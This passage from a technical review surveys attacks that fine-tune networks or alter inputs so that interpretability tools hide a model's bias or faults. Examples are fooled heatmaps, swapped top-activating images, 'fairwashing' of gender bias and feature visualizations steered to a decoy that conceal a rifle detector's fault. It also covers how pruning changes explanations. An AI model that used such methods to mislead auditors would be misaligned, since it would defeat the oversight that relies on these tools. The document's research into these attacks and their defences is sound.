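*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a hypothetical developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. A regulator can check the model's accuracy with held-out data but needs an explanation method to find the bias. The developer leaves the bias in place and fine-tunes the model until the explanations no longer show it. In a demonstration on census data, this fine-tuning shifted importance scores away from both attributes and left accuracy essentially the same.

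The fine-tuning minimises

L = L_C + λL_F,

where L_C is the ordinary classification loss, L_F is a penalty that shrinks as the heatmaps approach what the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance. For "location fooling", the attacker draws a mask m that equals 1 in an irrelevant region, such as the border of the image, and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is the mean squared difference between heatmap and mask:

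L_F = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/d) ‖hᵢ − m‖²,

where hᵢ is the heatmap for training image i, n is the number of images and d is the number of values in a heatmap. "Top-k fooling" instead penalises any score left on the pixels that mattered most in the original network, and "centre-mass fooling" rewards distance from the original centre. All three hide the true explanation without substituting a particular false one. "Active fooling" does substitute one, by swapping the heatmaps for two classes, so that the map for "elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture.

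The fooling success rate is the share of validation images on which the manipulation worked:

FSR = (number of images whose test loss tᵢ lies in the range R) ÷ (number of images).

The test loss and the range that counts as success depend on the type of fooling. Location fooling succeeds if the mean squared difference between the heatmap and the mask is at most 0.2, and top-k fooling succeeds if the test loss for the original top pixels is at most 0.3. Centre-mass fooling succeeds if the heatmap's centre has moved by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. Active fooling succeeds if the new "elephant" map's rank correlation with the old "fire engine" map is at least 0.5 higher than its rank correlation with the old "elephant" map. Heo and colleagues chose these cutoffs empirically, so we can't tell from a 90% success rate for one type and a 60% rate for another which changed the heatmaps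 more.

The researchers manipulated three ImageNet classifiers and tested each on 10,000 validation images. The table gives the fooling success rate when the auditor uses the same heatmap method that the attacker targeted. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The researchers stopped this backward pass at a late layer, which produces a coarse map like Grad-CAM's.

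| Type of fooling | VGG19, LRP | VGG19, Grad-CAM | ResNet50, LRP | ResNet50, Grad-CAM | DenseNet121, LRP | DenseNet121, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 87.5% | 89.2% | 83.2% | 97.3% | 26.6% | 81.8% |
| Top-k | 96.3% | 96.0% | 61.5% | 99.9% | 53.8% | 98.3% |
| Centre-mass | 99.9% | 81.0% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 51.9% | 72.7% |

The deception generalised to the validation images, which the attacker never used. It reduced top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct, by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. An auditor might notice a loss of three points, but only if they had the original network for comparison.

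The success of active fooling depended much more on the network. On 200 composite pictures, fine-tuning against LRP swapped about 95% of the maps for each class in VGG19, about a third in ResNet50, and none in DenseNet121. As with unit labels, it was easier to obscure the correct explanation than to produce a specific false one.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning changes only the explanation or also the evidence that the network uses. Using DenseNet121, they disturbed parts of each image in order of their supposed importance and recorded the effect on the prediction. The original heatmap's ordering had almost the same effect on the manipulated network as on the original one, while the false heatmap's ordering did worse than a random one. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, although its heatmaps highlighted other parts.

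Adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50, as an auditor might try in order to remove the manipulation, did not radically change the fooling success rate. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when noise was added to the original network. This is only weak evidence that a manipulation would survive pruning, because pruning deletes selected weights instead of adding noise. Engineers normally fine-tune a network after pruning it, so a developer who prunes first could carry out the manipulation during what looks like routine fine-tuning.

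Using a second heatmap method is a better check, at least against a careless attacker. When the researchers targeted Grad-CAM with location fooling on ResNet50, they fooled it on 97.3% of images but fooled LRP on only 0.8%. Targeting LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 42.1%. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Like integrated gradients, it combines gradients from many points, in this case by averaging them over several noisy copies of an image. Producing a visually convincing false SmoothGrad map lowered top-5 accuracy by around 10 percentage points. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

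### Replacing the images that describe a unit

Heatmaps describe predictions, but the same kind of fine-tuning can change how a unit appears. An auditor often judges a unit by its top-activating images, on which MILAN's descriptions also depend. Nanfack and colleagues, whose attack on whole layers came up earlier, minimise

αL_A + (1 − α)L_M,

where L_A is the attack loss and L_M compares the network's output probabilities with those of the original. L_M keeps the predictions close to the original but leaves the attacker free to change what happens inside the network.

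Their "push-down" attack takes the ten top images of every unit in a layer and drives the unit's activations on them towards zero. For unit j with activation map fⱼ and top images x*, the loss is

L_A = Σⱼ Σ_x* ‖fⱼ(x*)‖².

Other images then take the vacant places. The "push-up" attack lets the attacker choose the replacements from a set of decoys, such as 100 photographs of goldfish. It adds a penalty whenever an ordinary image activates a unit more strongly than a decoy does. If it succeeded completely, every unit in the layer would appear to detect goldfish.

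Two scores measure the attack's effect. Kendall's τ compares how a unit ranks a large set of images before and after the attack. It is 1 if the order is unchanged and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. CLIP-δ uses CLIP's image encoder to measure how much less the new top images resemble the old ones than the old ones resemble each other. A higher value means a larger change in meaning. The table gives averages over all the units in a layer of AlexNet, except in the last row.

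| Layer and attack | CLIP-δ | Kendall's τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv5, fine-tuning without an attack | 0.001 | 0.969 | 56.5% |
| Conv5, push-down | 0.249 | 0.530 | 56.2% |
| Conv5, push-up | 0.150 | 0.654 | 56.3% |
| Conv3, push-down | 0.127 | 0.573 | 56.1% |
| Conv1, push-down | 0.043 | 0.682 | 56.1% |
| EfficientNet, layer 7, push-down | 0.262 | 0.503 | 77.5% |

In the first row, which is the control, fine-tuning alone hardly changed the top images, so the attack loss must be responsible for the rest of the change. Later layers were easier to manipulate than early ones, as in the attack on probe images, although here the attacker controls the weights instead of the pixels. Early layers detect edges and colours that the rest of the network depends on, and the attacker has fewer weights to adjust before them.

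A unit's description can change completely while most of its behaviour stays the same. After the push-up attack, five of the top six images for one unit were goldfish, but its τ was 0.74. The top images are a tiny part of the unit's response, and an attacker needs to change little beyond them.

Nanfack and colleagues found little sign that the attack moves a unit's original behaviour to a neighbouring unit, where a patient auditor would find it. They call this possibility the whack-a-mole problem. To test for it, they compared each unit's original top images with those of all the other units after the attack. The closest match was generally no closer than one already present in the original network. They acknowledge that their scores for detecting such a move may be imperfect.

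The "fairwashing" attack is the closest to the problem an auditor faces. It targeted 200 units near the end of AlexNet whose MILAN descriptions related to people. For each unit, the attack loss reduces the gap between the average activations for images of men and of women, and the gap between the average squared activations. The images that most strongly activated the units became more balanced by gender. For unit 800, the ratio of the less common gender to the more common one among the top 30 images almost doubled.

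After the attack, an auditor who looked at the units would see an improvement, but the network's decisions were nearly as unequal as before. The gap between genders in the share of actual baseball players the network recognised fell only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points. The gap stayed at 12.3 points for bridegrooms and 5.3 for scuba divers, while overall accuracy rose from 56.45% to 56.56%.

### Steering a synthetic picture to a chosen image

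Auditors can also generate a picture of what a unit responds to with synthetic feature visualization, which starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the unit's activation. The push-down and push-up attacks barely affected these pictures. One unit's synthetic picture still suggested cats when most of its top images were goldfish. But Nanfack and colleagues had not tried to change the synthetic pictures, so this does not show that the pictures are hard to manipulate.

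Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) attacked feature visualizations directly in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. Visualizing a unit starts with a random image and gradually changes it into a finished picture, and the images along the way look nothing like photographs. An attacker can therefore change the unit's response to these images while leaving its response to photographs almost unchanged.

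The attacker first defines a "slingshot zone" around the likely starting images, a "landing zone" around the chosen target image and a "tunnel" that joins them. Inside the tunnel, the unit's activation should follow

φ(q) = −(γ/2)‖q_t − q‖² + C,

where q is the current image in the coordinates that the visualization method uses, q_t is the target, and γ and C are constants. The gradient of this function is γ(q_t − q), which points straight at the target. If the method takes steps of size s, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − sγ. With s = 0.1 and γ = 2, for example, each step removes a fifth of the distance, and after ten steps about 11% is left.

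The proof of convergence covers only this plain procedure. Visualization tools often shift, scale or rotate the image between steps to get a clearer picture, and Bareeva and colleagues tested those versions by experiment.

Their fine-tuning objective is αL_P + (1 − α)L_M. The manipulation loss L_M is the mean squared difference between the unit's actual gradient and γ(q_t − q) at points sampled from the tunnel. The preservation loss L_P keeps the activations of the unit and the rest of its layer close to their original values on real images. This is stricter than preserving only the output probabilities, because it also constrains the network's internal behaviour.

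An attack on ResNet-50 was designed to make the picture for the "wolf spider" output resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. Lower values of α gave manipulation more weight. At α = 0.64, accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the picture's average CLIP similarity to the target over 100 runs rose from 0.53 to 0.69. The picture had the dog's eyes, the spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the photograph. At α = 0.90, the attack had no effect. At α = 0.40, accuracy fell to 66.58% and the resemblance did not improve.

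A second demonstration shows what an attacker might hide. The researchers trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP with false labels, so that it classified every assault rifle as harmless. The internal feature for assault rifles would have exposed the fault, so they manipulated the feature's picture to show a gentoo penguin. The picture's similarity to the penguin photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88, and the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly. The detector's accuracy on other weapons fell from 99.3% to 98.0%.

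The attack worked better on larger networks. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 versions of VGG on CIFAR-10, with different depths and widths, and tried to turn the picture for "cat" into a goldfish. The shallowest and narrowest version lost 50.8 percentage points of accuracy, while the deepest and widest lost 2.3 and produced a closer likeness to the goldfish. This suggests that manipulating a network with fewer spare parameters does more damage to its accuracy, which would favour pruning. But the researchers trained the small networks at that size from the start. A large network with 90% of its weights set to zero still has all its units, and may behave quite differently from one that was always small.

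As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose also looking at the unit's top-activating photographs. For the rifle feature, the top 100 images before and after the attack had a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared images divided by the number of distinct images across both sets) of 0.84. For the wolf spider unit it was 0.56, and only the top-ranked image showed a Dalmatian. The push-down and push-up attacks instead produce misleading top photographs and leave the synthetic picture nearly unchanged. Comparing the photographs with the synthetic picture should therefore expose either kind of attack when used alone, though a later attack, ProxPulse, targets both kinds of picture.

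### Concept vectors, concept bottlenecks and sound

Similar attacks also work on methods that explain predictions through concepts. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) trains a linear probe on example images of a concept, such as stripes, then measures how much moving an activation towards "stripes" raises the score for a class such as "zebra". *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* alters the example images, within ε = 8/255, to move their activations towards those of a different concept. Altered pictures of corgis then make "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs, although the network and the images being explained are unchanged.

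The altered examples also affected a form of feature visualization that uses a concept to steer the image. The distance between attacked and clean visualizations was 1.34 to 1.39, compared with 0.26 between two clean runs. But adding Gaussian noise to the examples produced distances of 1.14 to 1.21, so most of this change did not require an attacker. Example images altered to mislead TCAV on one network also misled it on two networks with other architectures.

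A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept is present, then predicts the class from those estimates alone. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) alter an image to erase concepts, introduce false ones or do both without changing the predicted class. In their medical example, an X-ray keeps its grade for disease severity but gets a high score for bone spurs, which could lead to needless treatment. Models that learned concepts and classes together were more vulnerable than models that learned the concepts first.

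*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies changes to a model's concept values that are supposed to change the predicted class, so this is closer to an ordinary attack on predictions. The paper's detailed results do not support its abstract's claim that a training defence raised the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. The setting that reached about 4,200 lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 61.6%, and the setting that kept accuracy at 70.2% reached only 14.3. The model has 312 concept values between 0 and 1, so no valid change to them can be larger than √312, or about 17.7. Therefore, 4,200 cannot be the distance an attacker would have to cover in a model that still tells classes apart. Anyone who measures the effect of pruning could make the same mistake by quoting the best robustness from one setting and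 the best accuracy from another.

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, extend the attack on inputs to detectors of computer-generated music. Their method penalises any added sound that rises above a masking threshold, the level below which the recording itself should hide it. They score each attack as

(1 − (C + T)/2) × K × Q,

where C is the cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps, T is their top-10 overlap, K is 1 if the predicted label stays the same and 0 otherwise, and Q is sound quality from 0 to 1. With C = 0.4, T = 0.2, Q = 0.9 and an unchanged label, the score would be 0.63. A changed label reduces it to zero.

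The researchers tested three attacks on three detectors using 100 recordings and ranked the nine combinations, with rank 1 for the most successful attack. Attacks on AST, a transformer, had an average rank of 3.0, compared with 7.8 for SpecTTTra, another attention-based network. Architecture evidently matters, but the ranks do not show how much the heatmaps changed. The evidence that people could not hear the changes to the recordings comes from software measures of sound quality, not from listeners.

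The table below compares these attacks with the probe-image attack. The fourth column matters most when testing a pruned network, because an attack that breaks its own constraint has failed, however much it changes the explanation.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Which measurement changes | What must stay fixed | How researchers score success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Less than a tenth of the probe images | Labels of units | The network; pixel changes within ε | Share of tested units with a new label |
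| Ghorbani and colleagues | The image behind the explanation | Saliency maps; influential training images | Predicted class; pixel changes within ε | Top-k overlap, rank correlation, centre shift |
| Heo and colleagues | Weights | Saliency maps for all images | Accuracy, approximately | Fooling success rate over validation images |
| Nanfack and colleagues, push-down and push-up | Weights | Top-activating images of a whole layer | Output probabilities, approximately | Kendall's τ and CLIP-δ, averaged over units |
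| Nanfack and colleagues, fairwashing | Weights | Gender balance of top-activating images | Output probabilities, approximately | Balance of top images; gap between the genders' activations |
| Bareeva and colleagues | Weights | Synthetic picture of one unit or feature | Activations on real images, approximately | Similarity of the picture to the target |
| *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* | Example images of a concept | TCAV scores; concept-steered pictures | The network; pixel changes within ε | Change in TCAV score; distance between pictures |
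| Sinha and colleagues | The input image | Concepts that the model reports | Predicted class; pixel changes within ε | Concepts that cross the threshold for being present |
| Sridhar | Concept values, through the input image | Concepts that the model reports | Nothing, since the class is supposed to change | Smallest concept change that alters the class |
| Kitłowski and colleagues | The recording | Heatmaps over time and frequency | Predicted label; sound quality | Heatmap change, weighted by sound quality |

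## How does pruning change explanations when nobody is attacking?

Pruning changes some of a network's labels and heatmaps even without an attack. If a researcher prunes a network, attacks it and compares the result with the original network, some of the differences will come from the pruning. Any test of an attack on a pruned network therefore needs a baseline showing how much pruning alone changes the explanations.

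### Unit labels after heavy weight pruning

Frankle and Bau provide the clearest baseline for unit labels. They considered three possibilities. Pruning might make no difference until accuracy falls, it might improve interpretability by removing weights that obscure a simpler function, or it might reduce interpretability by forcing the network to squeeze its concepts into fewer weights. They trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starting points, pruned each in repeated rounds with retraining, and ran Network Dissection on 2,048 units near the output. (They write that they removed the weights with the highest magnitudes, but the method they cite removes the lowest.)

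Accuracy matched the original network's until only 16.8% of the weights were left, a sparsity of about 83%. The numbers of labelled units and distinct concepts also held steady up to that point, then gradually declined. According to the paper's abstract, the decline starts past 90% sparsity, which is consistent with these results if the early losses were slight. At 90%, accuracy had dropped by one percentage point. Scenes and objects were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts such as colours. The results favour the first possibility, since pruning did not change the number of labelled units until it also reduced accuracy.

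Although the number of labelled units barely fell, many individual labels changed. At 89% sparsity, nearly 80% of the units that had a label in the original network still had one, and about 70% of those had the same label as before. So about 56% of the originally labelled units kept the same label, roughly 24% switched to another concept, and about 20% lost their label. Other units must have gained labels to keep the total nearly stable.

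An attack study could easily overstate the attacker's success by counting labels that pruning had already changed. Of 100 labelled units, 56 keep their labels when the network is pruned to 89% sparsity. If an attacker could then change 30% of the pruned network's labels (an invented figure), about 17 of those 56 would change, leaving 39 that match the original network. Comparing the attacked network with the original would therefore give a success rate of about 61%, twice the true figure. In the notation introduced earlier, the right comparison is between ℓ(p, X′) and ℓ(p, X), which both come from the pruned network.

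The 56% also does not isolate the effect of missing weights. Frankle and Bau reset the surviving weights after each round to give the pruned network more room to form new representations, but they did not put an unpruned network through the same resets, so some of the turnover may come from retraining. Near-ties probably contribute too, since Yan and colleagues found that resampling the probe images was enough to change some labels in an unpruned ResNet-50. Ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps the trained weights, might preserve more labels.

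Filter pruning could give a different result. Frankle and Bau suggest that a network with fewer filters might lose concepts because it has less room for them. If the deleted filters were never needed, though, the number of labelled units might stay the same while their share of the layer rises.

### Sharper heatmaps and blurred concepts

Several newer studies ask whether pruning makes heatmaps better, and they mostly use two measures. The first is how concentrated a heatmap is. For a map with d pixels, sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, divide them by their total, and call the results s₁ to s_d. The Gini index is

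G = 1 − 2 Σₖ sₖ (d − k + 0.5) ÷ d.

A map that spreads its score evenly over four pixels has an index of 0. The index is 0.4 for scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.75 when one pixel has the entire score. Researchers call a concentrated map "sparse", which is a different property from the sparsity of the weights.

The second measure is faithfulness, which is how well a map identifies the evidence the network uses. A common test removes the pixels the map ranks highest, fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels and records how quickly accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that those pixels mattered to the network's predictions.

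Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, applied both measures to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They pruned the smallest weights across the whole network, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained. Accuracy was 84.2% before pruning and stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% up to 70% sparsity, so loss of accuracy cannot explain the changes in the heatmaps.

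Light pruning made the heatmaps more concentrated. The gain levelled off after about 10% sparsity for simple gradient maps and about 20% for integrated gradients. Faithfulness peaked at 20% sparsity for simple gradient maps, but for integrated gradients it improved only beyond 30% and was highest at 50% to 70%. The best amount of pruning therefore depends on which heatmap method an auditor uses. Both kinds of map looked clearest at 10% to 30% sparsity, and background noise began to return at 50%.

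The researchers also looked at concepts, using a method called CRAFT. CRAFT cuts images that the network assigns to a class into patches, records the network's activations on each patch, and breaks those activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. Each pattern counts as a concept, which people can inspect by viewing the patches where it is strongest. CRAFT then varies the strength of each pattern to measure how much the network's output depends on it.

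For the class "parachute", the most important concept in the unpruned network was brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. Pruning 10% or 20% of the weights largely preserved such concepts. At 30% and above, parachute features increasingly appeared together with water, unrelated textures and folds of fabric. At 70%, the top concept still contained parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant. This is a visual judgement about one class, so it is much weaker evidence than the label counts for 2,048 units. Still, it shows that how interpretable a pruned network appears can depend on the measure, because integrated gradients scored as most faithful at about the sparsity where the concepts were least coherent.

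The CRAFT result also seems to conflict with Frankle and Bau, who found no loss of concepts up to 83% sparsity. The networks and training data differ, and CRAFT identifies patterns across many units, while Network Dissection scores each unit separately. A pattern can come to mix canopies and water while enough individual units still pass the cutoff for some concept.

*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers for American and German traffic signs. It removed only 10% to 20% of each network, so its results don't cover heavy pruning. The paper describes the pruned networks' maps as clearer and better focused on details such as the outline of the pedestrian on a sign, but the Gini index does not support this. For the main network trained on American signs, pruning after training changed the index by at most 0.01. Pruning individual weights before training lowered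 it by 0.04 to 0.06, and pruning 10% of whole structures before training lowered it by 0.21 to 0.25.

When the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels from the American signs, accuracy usually fell faster for pruned networks than for unpruned ones. They interpret this as a gain in faithfulness. On the German signs, the curves for pruned and unpruned networks overlapped. Accuracy might also fall faster because pruned networks are more sensitive to missing pixels of any kind. Testing both networks on images with randomly chosen pixels removed would help to separate the two explanations.

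In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues scored heatmaps against outlines of the objects in each picture. They measured the share of a heatmap's total score that falls inside the outline, and the share of the outline that the highest-scoring pixels cover. They pruned four ImageNet classifiers step by step. ResNet-18 improved in both accuracy and heatmap scores at 15% sparsity, and ResNet-50 did so at 25.8%. The other two classifiers were vision transformers, a newer type of image network. For one, no sparsity level improved both accuracy and heatmap scores, and the other showed only a partial improvement.

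In the two ResNets, heatmap scores held steady or rose as heavier pruning reduced accuracy. This can happen because the score depends on how well a map highlights the object, whether or not the network identifies it correctly. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, as "sturgeon" before pruning, then as "chameleon" and "Komodo dragon" as sparsity rose. The heatmaps increasingly emphasised scaly texture and the pattern of a net, so they could still fall on or near the fish.

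### When the explanation moves but the prediction stays

In *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, Tan (2024) found that removing only the least important neurons caused no noticeable change in predictive performance but "dramatically corrupted" the explanations from most of the popular methods tested. According to Suwal and colleagues, Tan did not fine-tune the networks after pruning, so retraining cannot have caused this change, though it could have caused the label turnover in ResNet-50.

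An explanation can change after pruning and still be accurate. Stability measures how closely the pruned network's heatmap matches the original network's, whereas faithfulness measures how well a heatmap reflects the behaviour of the network that produced it. Suppose that an unpruned network diagnoses a condition from the left lung and its pruned version uses the right lung. Faithful heatmaps of the two networks would not overlap, so stability would be zero. An auditor who inspects only the pruned network needs faithfulness, but one who wants to reuse explanations from the original network also needs stability.

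Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, measured the stability and faithfulness of explanations separately on medical images. They trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, and tested four pruning methods at sparsities up to 95%, with three random seeds for each setting. For stability, they computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the top 20% of pixels in the Grad-CAM maps before and after pruning. Two random selections of 20% would share about 4% of the image and together cover 36%, so the score expected by chance is about 0.11. For faithfulness, they covered the highlighted regions in 20 steps and averaged the relative drop in the network's confidence.

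The four methods were magnitude pruning, random pruning, SNIP and GraSP. SNIP scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the training loss's sensitivity to that weight. For example, a hypothetical weight of 0.1 with a sensitivity of 5 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.6 with a sensitivity of 0.2 scores 0.12. If only one of these were deleted, magnitude pruning would delete the first and SNIP would delete the second. GraSP tries to keep the weights that help gradients flow through the network in later training.

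With SNIP, the heatmaps' stability declined gradually as sparsity rose, but their faithfulness stayed roughly level up to 95% sparsity, even though predictions got worse. GraSP changed the heatmaps immediately but little after that, and they also remained fairly faithful. Magnitude pruning kept the heatmaps almost identical at low sparsity, but then stability, faithfulness and accuracy collapsed together. Random pruning ruined the heatmaps almost immediately. Accuracy fell earlier for rare diseases than for common ones, but the heatmaps for rare diseases did not consistently deteriorate first.

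The researchers traced the collapse to the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to weight a layer's activation maps. The table shows the percentages of gradients and activations that had shrunk to nearly zero at 95% sparsity in the networks trained on chest X-rays.

| Pruning method | ResNet-50, gradients near zero | ResNet-50, activations near zero | DenseNet-121, gradients near zero | DenseNet-121, activations near zero |
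|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 58.4% | 65.5% | 14.9% |
| SNIP | 30.0% | 48.7% | 76.2% | 51.1% |
| GraSP | 76.3% | 55.7% | 93.3% | 41.7% |
| Magnitude | 100.0% | 3.4% | 99.7% | 27.8% |
| Random | 96.5% | 32.1% | 97.9% | 67.2% |

After magnitude pruning, ResNet-50's units were still active, and fewer of their activations were near zero than in the original network. But changes in these activations barely affected the class score, so the weights Grad-CAM gave to the activation maps were close to zero. Network Dissection uses only activations, so it could still assign labels to units in a network whose heatmaps have become meaningless. An interpretability measurement that stays stable after pruning is therefore poor evidence that a different kind of measurement will too.

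These results do not show that SNIP chooses better weights than magnitude pruning. Khalid and colleagues applied SNIP and GraSP before training the networks on medical images, so the remaining weights could adapt, but they applied magnitude and random pruning to trained networks and did not retrain them. They acknowledge this difference, which could account for much of the gap.

*A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, by Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, compares weight pruning with filter pruning in networks that perform several tasks at once, such as outlining objects and estimating how far away they are. Weight pruning up to 90% sparsity had little effect on faithfulness, but faithfulness declined at high sparsity in networks that had lost whole filters or channels. This comparison has a similar problem, because the weight-pruned networks also had a different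 architecture from the others, so the type of pruning may not be the cause. Faithfulness declined along with performance, and the researchers argue that developers would be unlikely to deploy such networks anyway.

### Why a more concentrated heatmap need not be more robust

The sharper maps from lightly pruned networks don't by themselves show that those networks resist attack, although adversarial training often produces both sparser heatmaps and more robust predictions. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two occur together in that case and shows how one can occur without the other.

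Suppose that an attacker may change every pixel by at most ε. For small ε, the most that the attacker can change the network's score f is approximately

ε × Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

which the attacker achieves by moving each pixel in whichever direction helps. The sum of absolute gradients is called the ℓ1 norm. Training against this attack penalises the ℓ1 norm, and statisticians have long known that such a penalty tends to push many values to zero or close to it. A gradient heatmap displays these same values, so it becomes sparse.

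Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks, using a close variant of ordinary adversarial training. The proof applies in the limit where the numbers of neurons and training examples grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates. In their experiments with deeper networks (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet), training with a larger ε likewise lowered the ℓ1 norm and made the gradients sparser.

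The effect depends on the kind of attack used in training. If the attacker is limited by the Euclidean size of the overall change, training penalises the Euclidean length of the gradient, which makes the gradient smaller without favouring zeros. In the experiments, training against such attacks did not make the maps sparser, although it too is a defence. Neither did weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. The theory does not cover pruning, but magnitude pruning resembles weight decay more than it resembles adversarial training, because pruning and weight decay both act on the size of the weights and neither directly penalises gradients with respect to pixels.

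A heatmap can also be sparse without the network being robust. Consider three networks whose gradients on four pixels are (1, 1, 1, 1), (4, 0, 0, 0) and (8, 0, 0, 0). The first map has a Gini index of 0 and the other two have 0.75. With ε = 0.01, an attacker can change the first two networks' scores by 0.04 and the third's by 0.08, so neither network with a sparse map is harder to attack than the first. The Gini index ignores the overall size of the gradients, which determines how much an attacker can change the score.

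This example concerns predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that whether an attacker can change the heatmap itself depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. If a small change to the image turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 4), the map is as sparse as before but highlights a different pixel. A single map's sparsity doesn't indicate how likely such a change is.

Adversarial training does not always make maps sparser. Suwal and colleagues found that it lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 in the main network on American traffic signs, but raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on German signs.

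### Sparse autoencoders on pruned language models

Researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of a language model's individual neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Let x be the list of d activations at some point in the model. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list z and then back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

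where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights and σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as words that begin with "s".

An autoencoder learns from one model's activations. Pruning that model changes the activations, so the autoencoder's features and their labels may no longer fit. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) tested this with existing autoencoders for four language models, from 70 million to 9 billion parameters. It did not retrain the autoencoders or the pruned models, which avoids the main uncertainty in the ResNet-50 results.

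They compared magnitude pruning with two methods that also use the model's activations. Wanda multiplies each squared weight by the average squared size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. For example, if a weight of 0.2 receives inputs of about 10 and a weight of 0.5 receives inputs of about 1, their scores are 0.04 × 100 = 4 and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight because it is smaller, shifting the activation by about 2, while Wanda would remove the second and shift it by only about 0.5. SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs.

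Gupte and colleagues call the average squared shift in a layer's activations the perturbation energy, E. If R is the autoencoder's average squared error before pruning, their bound on the error afterwards simplifies to

(√R + (1 + L)√E)²,

where L limits how far the autoencoder's output can move when its input moves by one unit. With R = 1, L = 1 and E = 0.25, the error can grow from 1 to at most 4. The bound explains why a method that keeps E small should do less harm to the features. Because it is only an upper limit, it can't predict the actual damage.

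The table shows averages for the nine middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, at 50% sparsity. Higher values are better in every row.

| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activations | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
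| Spurious correlation removal | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The metrics in the last two rows test whether the features still do what their labels suggest. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then switch off the features for gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one concept disrupts detection of that concept but not of others.

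After magnitude pruning, the score for how well the autoencoder preserved the model's output (the first row) fell by less than 3%, but spurious correlation removal fell by 57% and targeted probe perturbation by 79%. An auditor who checked only the first score would conclude that the features still worked. Wanda and SparseGPT did better, but their scores on the last two measures still fell by 21% to 39%, more than the 15% to 25% that Gupte and colleagues give in their text.

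The theory predicts that magnitude pruning will do the most damage, and it usually did. The theory also implies that SparseGPT should do the least, because it comes closest to minimising E, yet Wanda scored higher on most measures in these layers. The middle layers were damaged the most overall, although their own perturbation energy was the lowest. This suggests that damage builds up from earlier layers, which a bound for one layer at a time does not capture.

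Results also varied between models. In Mistral-7B, spurious correlation removal hardly changed under any of the pruning methods, although magnitude pruning still cut targeted probe perturbation by more than half. Autoencoders were available for only three of that model's layers. The pruned Gemma model may have lost much of its general ability. Its perplexity was 212 after Wanda and 141 after SparseGPT, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 212 or 141 equally likely tokens. Some of the features may have stopped working because the model no longer represented the concepts properly.

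### Removing attention layers

A developer can also prune a language model by deleting whole attention layers, which let the model combine information from different parts of a text. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 of these layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, without retraining them. They started with the layers whose output was most similar to their input, assuming that these layers do the least.

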